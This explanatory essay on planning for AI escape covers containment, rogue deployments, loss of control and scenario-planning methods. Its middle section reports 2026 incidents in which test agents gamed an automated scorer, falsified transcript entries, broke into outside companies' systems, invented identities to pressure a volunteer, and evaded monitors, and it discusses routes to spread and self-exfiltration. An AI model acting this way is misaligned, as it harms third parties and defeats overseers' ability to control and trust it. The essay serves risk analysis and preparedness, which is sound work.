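# Planning for AI escape when containment may fail: scenarios, worst cases and existential risk

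## What containment, escape and spread mean, and the planning problem they create

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence run their systems inside technical and organisational barriers, collectively called containment. These barriers determine which computers a system can use, whether it can connect to the internet, and what it is allowed to do. For example, a system might be allowed to edit a company's code but not to spend the company's money. An escape occurs when an AI system acts outside these barriers without authorisation.

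Planning for AI escape means deciding in advance what developers, governments and the operators of essential services would do if containment failed. It is separate from strengthening containment, just as a building's evacuation plan is separate from its fire prevention. Having a plan does not mean that escape is expected or that containment can be neglected. In AI, this kind of planning is much newer than work on prevention. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, observes that researchers have concentrated almost entirely on prevention and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

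### Kinds of escape

An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, its weights, and the software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training produces the weights, and running an advanced model takes powerful computers. An agent is a model with tools that turn its outputs into actions, such as running a program or sending a message, often over many steps with little human oversight. Developers confine agents to a sandbox for some training and testing. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions and restrict what those actions can affect.

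Computer security specialists also use "containment" to mean halting an incident that is already under way, and Gruetzemacher follows them. "Response" is the clearer name for this, because the halting comes after an escape and the barriers exist before it.

People use "escape" for several events that differ in where the system runs and who can still switch it off. In the mildest, an agent acts outside its test environment while its model still runs on the developer's machines. The agent may reach other organisations' computers and do real damage there, but the developer can still stop it by ending the run. Ordinary programs that the agent left on outside machines may keep running. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and entered another company's systems, OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

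A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. A human thief might copy the weights, or the AI system might do so itself, which researchers call self-exfiltration. A stolen file is a failure of containment, but it becomes an escaped system only when somebody or something runs it. An agent can also leave its sandbox without its weights being copied, so whether it left and whether a copy exists are questions that need separate evidence. The commentary *…but have the weights left the server?* makes this point about the July incident. It considers an undetected copy not especially likely, but argues that developers should have to show, after every sandbox escape, that no copy is running elsewhere.

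A system can also escape while still running on its operators' computers. METR, an evaluation organisation, defines a rogue deployment in its *Progress Report* (2026) as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term comes from Redwood Research's post *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which sorts possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve such a deployment. An AI system might also cause a catastrophe without one, while doing work its operators assigned to it.

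The most likely setting for a covert deployment is a developer's own internal use of AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff there can sometimes change a system's instructions and its connections to other tools, and one AI system may call on others with little human involvement. Regulations are unclear in places about whether they cover internal use, according to the paper. A rogue deployment in this setting would run on the company's own hardware, alongside thousands of legitimate processes. The company could switch it off immediately if it knew about it. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the Redwood Research post, later commented that such deployments are probably a more important concern than self-exfiltration for reducing the risk from AI agents that a company uses internally.

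An escaped AI system has spread when it runs on many machines that its developer does not control. Those machines might belong to cloud providers in several countries, or to owners who don't know what is running on them. The developer cannot stop these copies by revoking passwords or shutting down its own data centre. Stopping them requires the cooperation of many parties, each of which must first find out that it has a copy.

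A rogue deployment might copy weights to an outside machine, and that copy might then multiply. A planner who hears only that "an AI has escaped" does not know whether stopping it will take one command to one data centre or an international search.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is narrower and worse than escape. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

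The second half of the definition was different in the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps that older wording. It depends on whether anyone can see a way to regain control, while the newer definition depends on what regaining control would cost. Suppose that an escaped system would certainly stop if a dozen countries cut the power to their data centres for a month. The 2025 wording arguably excludes this case because the path is clear, but the 2026 wording includes it because the shutdown would be enormously costly. The newer version is more useful for planners because it takes the cost of the remedy into account and separates cases that are recoverable at great cost from those that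 are not recoverable.

Other reports use "loss of control" more loosely. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, applies the term to any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. It also reports that governments and developers have no common framework for analysing such events. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a graded scale instead of a single threshold. Its researchers drew 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works and compared them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). The scenarios fell into three bands. "Deviation" covers events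 that cause some harm but fall below the economic threshold the United States government uses to classify an event as national in scale. "Bounded" loss of control means great damage that people can still stop, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. The 2026 definition leaves out most of what Apollo Research calls deviation.

An AI system can escape without a loss of control. The 2025 report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. If an agent leaves its sandbox and then stops when the developer ends the run, it has escaped, but regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

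Loss of control can also happen without an escape. People might hand so many decisions to AI systems, and trust them so readily, that meaningful oversight lapses even though no barrier has failed. Both editions of the report call this passive loss of control, to distinguish it from active loss of control, in which the systems' behaviour undermines human control. The Singapore Consensus adds the possibility that people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. A plan for escapes helps a good deal with deliberate release, which also leaves a system running outside containment, but it helps rather little with passive loss of control.

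### From escape to catastrophe

In the usual account of how an escape leads to catastrophe, the escaped system acquires resources, copies itself, withstands attempts to shut it down, and then causes large-scale harm. Each of these steps can fail to happen.

An escaped model needs hardware, electricity and network connections, which it must either take by stealth or obtain with money or accounts. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control system would depend on: data centres, networks, power, industrial production and autonomous robots. In this analysis, the system would need all five to keep working at global scale, but only some of them to survive in one place or region. An escaped model that cannot secure even the first few remains tied to the machines on which it started.

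The weights of an advanced model make a large file, and a copy is useless on a machine too weak to run the model. A copy also has to be kept running. For example, it stops if the cloud provider hosting it closes the account for non-payment.

*Resistance to shutdown.* The owners of the machines an escaped system has copied itself to may notice the copies and delete them. Removal becomes difficult if the system hides copies, moves them faster than people can find them, or deters anyone from interfering. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once emergency measures relax. Somani and colleagues note that efforts to stop an escaped system may be ineffective if it has gained control over significant resources before anyone detects it.

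A system that persists must also act destructively to cause large-scale harm. The 2026 report lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. A widely copied system might be only a costly nuisance if it has no tendency towards harmful behaviour, and one with harmful tendencies might do limited damage if it cannot reach anything vital.

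The arithmetic of a chain is simple. Writing a vertical bar for "given that", the probability of reaching catastrophe by this route is

P(escape) × P(resources | escape) × P(copying | escape, resources) × P(resistance | all of these) × P(harm | all of these).

Because every factor is at most one, catastrophe by this route is never more probable than escape, and it is less probable if any link has a real chance of failing. But estimating each factor separately and multiplying the results would be a mistake, because success at one link is evidence of the ability to manage the next. A system capable enough to obtain computers against opposition, for example, is probably also better than average at copying itself and avoiding removal. The later factors may therefore be larger than they look in isolation. According to the 2026 report, however, a system would have to combine many capabilities,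 in sequence and over long periods, in the real world and not only in a laboratory.

An escaped agent with access to a power grid or a payment system could also do serious damage without copying itself, and a rogue deployment inside an AI company might do its worst damage inside that company. The 2026 report lists three features of a deployment environment that are relevant to this risk: how critical the connected systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do.

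The conditions for disaster can also exist for some time while nothing happens, and an outside observer might see nothing wrong. Apollo Research calls it a "state of vulnerability" when at least one highly advanced system has, or could acquire by itself, enough capability, resources and permissions for a single malfunction to cause a bounded or strict loss of control.

### The planning problem

A risk is the possibility of harm, usually measured by how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. Insurers can estimate both for house fires because houses burn every day. Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model of how things work, or the value of the outcomes. Both editions of the International AI Safety Report describe loss of control in nearly these terms, as a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually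 ambiguous".

Forecasts and scenarios are easy to confuse when planning for AI escape. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, based on past and present data. A scenario is a consistent description of one way events could go, which planners use to test their plans. "Copies of a stolen model are running in four countries and nobody knows who started them" can be a good scenario even if its author thinks it improbable. Unlike a forecast, a scenario can still be good if events contradict it, as long as it is coherent and exposes a weakness in somebody's plan.

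A contingency plan is made in advance and carried out only if a stated event occurs. Preparing it takes resources, and carrying it out takes more, though that may never be necessary. The most serious risks to prepare for are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most escapes would not be existential catastrophes, and Gruetzemacher points out that even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction.

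Engineers rehearsing how to shut down a spreading system can't spend that time improving the sandbox meant to contain it, and regulators must also budget for other dangers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes bodies such as the European Commission's AI Office as having to divide scarce resources among several kinds of risk with incomplete information. Public bodies already set different priorities. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, according to the same paper, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

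Most of the preparation also has to come before the event. A government that wants to disconnect a data centre within minutes needs the legal authority, the contact list and the physical switch beforehand. Gruetzemacher thinks some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions, in which case only automatic measures already in place would act in time. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommend that developers set up and regularly practise procedures for escalating an alarm.

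Finally, the planner does not know whether containment will hold. Suppose the planner has a total effort B, and puts c into containment and the rest, B − c, into preparing for an escape. Let q(c) be the probability that containment fails, and D(B − c) the damage if it does. More effort on containment should lower q, but it leaves less for preparation and so raises D. A planner who knew how q and D respond to effort could compare the possible divisions by calculation. For AI escapes, however, q is disputed and estimates of D concern events that have never happened at full scale. Decision rules that do without these figures can favour different divisions. The planner still has to choose one, because putting all the effort into containment is also a division, and it leaves nothing ready if containment fails.

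## How uncertain containment is: the evidence up to late 2026

The best evidence on whether containment holds is an outside assessment of four AI companies and a series of real incidents, all from 2026. Most of the incidents happened while developers or their contractors were testing how well models can hack.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 could have started a rogue deployment and kept it going. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether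 they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards).

It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR wrote in its later summary that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They could finish some software projects that take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth and at predicting what an opponent would do. They routinely deceived people or overstepped limits when tasks were hard, though METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

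One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. This is less alarming than it sounds, because models at the time had to do their hard thinking in text that monitors could read, and monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

The process was voluntary, which limits what outsiders can conclude from it. A company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR also expected its main finding to become outdated within months, as improving capabilities made robust rogue deployments substantially more plausible. The finding also rests on the assumption that a company is actively investigating, and events at OpenAI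 that summer showed how much this assumption matters.

### The July 2026 incident

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells to the public. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Tens of thousands of agents were each supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet connection. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members and a Redwood Research colleague carried out on OpenAI's premises, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of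 the agents involved ran on the research model.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 exercises have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on impossible exercises looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They had worked out the correct answers within hours, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, a check OpenAI had never set up. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

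METR found that agents cooperated in ways that nobody had designed. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others, and some gathered information for the group by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples METR found were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, but human investigators would have had to rely on the same transcripts.

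On 11 July, the agents became able to run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of the worker processes behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed first, cutting the agents off on 13 July and announcing a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were attacking the company's own research systems. OpenAI connected the two events only on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

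OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. On 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed an internal software service, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the communication between agents was, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

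These dates are consistent with METR's spring assessment, but they also show its weak point. The agents did not hide their activity from investigators in June and early July, and the investigators found much of it but misjudged what it meant. OpenAI states that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Staff who receive such an alert must now pause the activity unless they can conclusively identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

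The attack was also weakening before anyone stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why, though it suspects that an outside process ended their runs. OpenAI cannot have ended them in response to the attack, because it did not yet know that its agents were involved.

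#### Whether weights left and what remained

OpenAI's report describes agents taking credentials, code and datasets, but no case of model weights leaving the company. METR's investigation cannot independently establish whether any did, because its scope excluded the extent of the security compromise and ended on 13 July. Six days later, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research cloud and read 956 stored secrets there. The public record therefore gives no sign that a copy of the weights left, but does not rule it out.

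Earlier runs had left keys and code in an internal service. On 19 July, agents using a different model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. This did not require any agent to keep running from one week to the next. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that had carried their messages.

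OpenAI also had difficulty shutting down the research model. By 23 July staff had locked down the weights and reported that every workload using its model family had been stopped. On 29 July OpenAI found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut that down too. The company was looking for its own model on its own computers, which is much easier than finding copies on other people's machines.

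### Disclosures by other developers and a government tester

News of the incident led Anthropic to search its records, and on 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, which made up three incidents. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In the worst of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then entered a security company's database.

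In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw at another company after Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models, accidentally gave it internet access (Fortune, 2026). Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests run by Irregular, but this became public only after Meta's case. Gemini stopped each time when it recognised that the company was real. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google saw no need to disclose the intrusions publicly because they did no harm.

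The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access for a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented human identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert, but by then the activity had been going on for up to three days. Nobody was watching the test itself, so the activity was caught only by general security monitoring.

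AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox. That is important evidence about the sandbox, but an agent can exceed its authorised limits without breaking out, so planners have to prepare for both cases.

Reports of new incidents continued into the autumn. Willison (2026), a programmer who has catalogued these events, records that outside researchers found OpenAI agents exchanging messages on public wikis and traced a May attack on RubyGems, a software distribution service, to the company's agents. The Wikimedia Foundation then looked for similar activity on its own sites and found some.

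### Two readings of the incidents

These events can be read as badly configured tests. OpenAI attributes the July incident to a rare combination of impossible exercises, models that persisted for very long periods and messages from other agents. In follow-up tests, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software that its customers use. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models stayed focused on their assigned exercises and showed no independent goals. Irregular says the Meta case involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated hacking, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. On this view, the remedy is mostly ordinary security work, such as disconnecting the tests properly and monitoring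 them.

Anthropic took a version of this view in July, when it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but later abandoned it. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the company had taken these statements more or less at face value. For its later assessment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and classes both as misalignment.

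Another Anthropic model halted its attack once it identified where it was, but when researchers reran that moment, it carried on in most of the repeats. So although Google notes that Gemini stopped all three times, that doesn't show it would stop reliably.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, drew a much more worrying conclusion from the July incident. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days and researched ways to falsify their own records. Cotra thinks another jump of this size could give agents a motive to maintain a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, and that frontier agents will probably be able to set one up within about six months of late August 2026. Such a deployment might then weaken the company's monitoring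 and draw in newer models, gaining influence as the company hands more of its work to AI. Her six-month estimate does not cover these later steps.

There are good reasons to doubt that the July agents were close to this. They were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. Their collective effort shrank as soon as the leading agents' runs ended. When Hugging Face cut off access, at least one agent treated the lockout as a temporary fault and waited. Cotra replies that agents that did so little to avoid human attention could have been much harder to find if they had tried to avoid it, so the next case may be less visible.

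The misconfiguration reading explains well how the agents got their opportunity, but it explains less well why some models went on once they had it, and Anthropic's experiments count against it on that point. It is also less reassuring about containment than it seems, because testing routinely involves running the most capable models with reduced safeguards. AISI describes the settings it used as common practice. Cotra's forecast extrapolates from a few cases across a period of fast change, and it concerns what agents will be able to do rather than how likely they are to do it. Results from newer models give some support to both sides. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time.

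### Whether an escaped system could spread

None of the disclosed incidents involved a model known to be running on machines outside its developer's control. The evidence that models could spread comes from analysis and laboratory tests. In 2024, METR studied "rogue replication", in which a population of AI agents supports itself and grows without human control. It found no decisive barrier but gave the threat lower priority than others.

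The main objection is that hosting a frontier model is expensive and conspicuous, because it takes many specialised chips. The July agents never faced this problem because they all ran on OpenAI's systems. They broke into a sandbox that somebody had rented from a cloud company and used it to run scripts and relay requests, but OpenAI could still have ended the whole operation by stopping the test.

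This objection is strongest for the largest models and weakens as smaller ones become more capable. It also overlooks the possibility that instructions, rather than model weights, could spread. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that the July incident had the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. In Green's example, one agent leaves instructions where another will read them, and they change the second agent's behaviour. If this happened among personal assistants that exchange email and shared documents, the weights would not need to be copied, and each assistant's owner would pay for the computing. The developers could still intervene wherever the assistants run on their servers, though they would first have to distinguish the affected assistants from millions of others.

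In 2025 AISI published tests of four parts of replication: obtaining resources, copying weights out, starting a copy on new machines and keeping it there. The best model at the time succeeded at many of the component tasks, but models had trouble with identity checks and with setting up deployments that would last. Models have improved so much since then that these results are better treated as a minimum than as an estimate of current ability. The tests also used simplified environments in which no defender was looking for the copies.

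### Why a count of incidents gives no probability of global spread

The evidence is much stronger for the early steps from escape to catastrophe than for the later ones. Several companies have now had real cases of escape. There is also some evidence that agents can acquire resources. They obtained accounts, credentials and the use of outside machines, but Mythos 5 failed to find money to pay for a phone number and had to look for a free alternative. The evidence on resistance to shutdown is indirect. Agents regained access after OpenAI rebuilt a service, but they did so by using a fault in the defences, not by fighting off people who were trying to delete them. The disclosed incidents provide no data on a model copying itself onto outside machines and operating there, or on catastrophic harm by an escaped system.

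Even for escape, the numbers do not give a usable rate. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, and AISI's ten in 122 are about one in 12. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, mostly because they counted different things. AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic searched a large set of runs where it thought agents might have had access. Neither rate applies to an agent doing ordinary work inside a company with its safeguards on.

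The count is also incomplete by an unknown amount. Anthropic missed an incident in its first search, Google did not disclose its cases for months, and outsiders uncovered the RubyGems attack. The count would also omit any escape that nobody detected, and a capable system that acted to avoid attention would be especially likely to go undetected.

No known escape has led to spread, but this is weak evidence that spread is unlikely. Suppose that ten escapes had occurred independently and none had spread. At the usual 95% standard, that record could not rule out a chance of spread as high as one in four per escape. If the true chance were 26%, all ten escapes would still fail to spread about one time in 20 (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

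The real cases are less informative than that. They were not independent, because the same contractor ran the tests behind many of them and one configuration error could affect several runs. They also involved models that developers have already replaced. An estimate of the chance of spread would have to apply to the next generation of models, which may be better at the steps where earlier ones fell short. The probability of global spread therefore remains deeply uncertain, even though the evidence of escape is now solid.

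## Why planners use several scenarios when they cannot trust one forecast

Planners can identify which plans would still work if an escaped AI system spread, even when nobody can say how likely that is. Scenario planning starts by asking which plans would work rather than how likely the spread is. The case for this approach goes back to a distinction between chances that people can and cannot measure.

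### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used the word "risk" only when the chances can be measured. People then know the pattern of outcomes across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records. An insurer can pool such cases until the total loss becomes fairly predictable. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group.

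Sandbox failures might one day count as a risk in this sense, because developers run hundreds of thousands of tests and could learn how often each kind fails. The global spread of an escaped system is an uncertainty because it has no past cases and we have only one world, so good outcomes elsewhere could not offset a loss.

Knight thought the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to how people should act in a single, isolated case. They turn their opinion into a rough probability and treat it like any other. In his view, few real decisions are that isolated, except those that stake a person's whole fortune or life. This is awkward for scenario planners, because planning for a catastrophic escape is that kind of decision. Knight's reasoning therefore suggests making a best guess at the probability and acting on it.

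Forty years later, Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that do not fit this advice. In his example, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. You win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn you choose has a stated colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked chose the urn with known contents, whether the winning colour was red or black.

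Let p be the probability they gave to drawing red from the unknown urn. Avoiding that urn when red wins implies p is below ½. Avoiding it when black wins implies 1 − p is below ½, so p must be above ½. No number satisfies both, so no single probability can explain the choices.

Ellsberg posed these bets as hypothetical questions, many of them to academics at his seminars, and gave people time to reconsider. Several leading theorists stood by their answers, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice those answers violated. A minority consistently preferred the unknown urn, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable. This informal evidence shows that careful people may treat a well-founded probability differently from a guess, even after hearing the argument against doing so. It cannot show that avoiding the unknown urn is wise.

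Ellsberg also proposed a rule that describes the majority's choices. It averages a bet's expected value on the person's best-guess probabilities with its expected value on the worst probabilities the person still finds reasonable. The weight ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the best guess:

value = ρ × (best-guess expected value) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value).

At ρ = ½, a bet on the known urn is worth $50, while a bet on either colour from the unknown urn is worth ½ × $50 + ½ × $0 = $25.

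Suppose two planners both put the chance of spread after an escape at 10%. The first bases this on records of a thousand escapes, while the second has taken the middle of expert guesses that run from 0.1% to 60%. A plan that works well at 10% but is disastrous at 60% may suit the first planner, but the second has good reason to look for a different plan.

### Deep uncertainty

Everybody knows that Ellsberg's unknown urn holds 100 balls of two colours and agrees on what a win is worth. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, the RAND researchers Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term "deep uncertainty" for problems that may lack even this structure, because the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes may be unknown or in dispute.

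AI escape involves all of these. Experts disagree about the model, since some expect spread to require copying a system's weights, while others think malicious instructions alone could spread. They also disagree about the probabilities within each model. People who agreed on both could still disagree about values, such as how many days without the internet they would accept to remove a small chance of extinction.

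In the conventional approach, which Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act", planners list the options, predict the consequences of each, weight them by likelihood and pick the option with the best average. Lempert and colleagues accept that this is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold. But they object that when many parties must decide together and the evidence allows a wide range of probabilities, each party tends to choose the probabilities that support the policy it already wanted. For example, a company that would have to pay for an emergency off-switch has a reason to favour a low estimate of the chance of escape, while a campaigner for the switch has a reason to favour a high one.

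People who disagree about a probability can still agree on a plan that does acceptably well under both of their estimates. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) report in *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* that the United Nations climate panel has increasingly drawn on methods for planning this way over 25 years, partly to make use of findings that matter for policy but in which scientists have less confidence. This shows that a large international body can use these methods, but it is not evidence that they led to better climate decisions.

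### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, pioneered the use of scenarios in the 1950s by writing out ways a war might begin and develop. Pierre Wack, an economist at the French arm of the oil company Shell, knew of Kahn's approach and wanted to try it in business. His account in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) is still the best-known argument for the practice.

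Wack complained that forecasts are usually right, so people come to trust them. But forecasts tend to assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail at turning points, when a good forecast would be most valuable. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It shrank by 1.8%. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) points out that The Economist's published forecast for 2011 contained no hint of that year's Arab uprisings or the Japanese earthquake and tsunami. No forecaster could have given the date of the earthquake, but a coastal town can plan an evacuation without it. Similarly, a forecast that the next AI test will stay inside its sandbox would nearly always be correct, but it would not help planners when an AI escaped.

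Shell's first scenarios, for France in 1970, were disappointing. The planners combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market, into four cases. Wack found that these restated the obvious and led only to simplistic, conflicting strategies. The exercise became useful when the planners began to separate what was uncertain from what past events had already determined. Wack gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which anyone who knows the river can say that a flood will reach the towns downstream within days.

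Some parts of an AI escape are settled, including the time defenders need for steps such as obtaining the legal authority to close a data centre.

In September 1972 Wack's team presented two families of scenarios to Shell's top management. In one, the oil supply was disrupted around 1975. In the other, energy stayed sufficient, and the planners spelled out what this would require. One version needed three "miracles" at once: large discoveries in every oil region, producing countries willing to drain their reserves for money they could not usefully spend, and no emergency that called for spare capacity. The scenarios let managers who had expected business as usual see how much they were assuming.

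An AI developer could examine its own comfortable assumptions in the same way. A developer that relies on containment with no backup plan assumes that every serious escape will set off an alarm and that staff will interpret every alarm correctly. OpenAI's staff misjudged several warnings before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The oil shock came in the autumn of 1973, well before the date in Shell's scenarios. By then Wack had learned that even well-received scenarios may change little. No more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 set. He concluded that planners had to change how managers understood their business, and he designed the 1973 scenarios around the managers' own concerns. The 1973 set included two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared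 too early. Planners for AI escape need a phantom scenario too, because a society could spend heavily on preparation and then see no escape for 15 years.

### Robust decision making

With Wack's method, managers get a few stories and must judge what to do about them. Lempert and colleagues wanted a more systematic way to compare plans. In their method, robust decision making, a computer generates hundreds to millions of futures, each with different assumptions about how the world works. Analysts use these futures to find a plan's weaknesses. They look for a plan that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, as judged by people with different values.

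Analysts start with a proposed plan and test it against many possible futures. For example, a government might plan for operators to cut a data centre's power within an hour of monitors finding an escaped AI system there. The analysts might then vary how long the system operates before anyone notices, how quickly it can start a copy elsewhere, how many sites it already occupies and which public services depend on the centre.

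Next they search for the conditions under which the plan fails. Let a be the time from the escape to the alarm, s the time from the alarm to the power cut, and x the time the system needs to start a working copy at another site. The plan stops the system if

a + s < x.

If x is 24 hours and s is one hour, the alarm must come within 23 hours of the escape. Halving s would extend that deadline by only 30 minutes. The delay before the alarm matters far more, and in the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise it was up to three days. With a three-day delay, the plan in this example would fail even if the power cut were instantaneous.

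The analysts then revise the plan where it failed. They could add monitoring that shortens a, or an automatic block on outgoing traffic that lengthens x while people investigate. Lempert and colleagues found that robust plans are often adaptive, meaning they change as new information arrives. They describe a related RAND technique, Assumption-Based Planning, in which planners look for "signposts", observations that indicate a need to change strategy. A confirmed copy at a second site would be a natural signpost here, because the government would then know that cutting power at the first site is no longer enough and that it has to begin a wider search.

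Planners test the revised plan against the same futures, and decision-makers compare what they gain with what they give up. A more sensitive alarm catches escapes sooner but also goes off more often by mistake. If false alarms shut a data centre for four hours once a month, its customers lose 48 hours of service a year. An AI safety researcher might accept that loss, while a hospital that stores its records there might not. The analysis cannot settle their disagreement, but both can use it to see how much sooner the more sensitive alarm would detect an escape.

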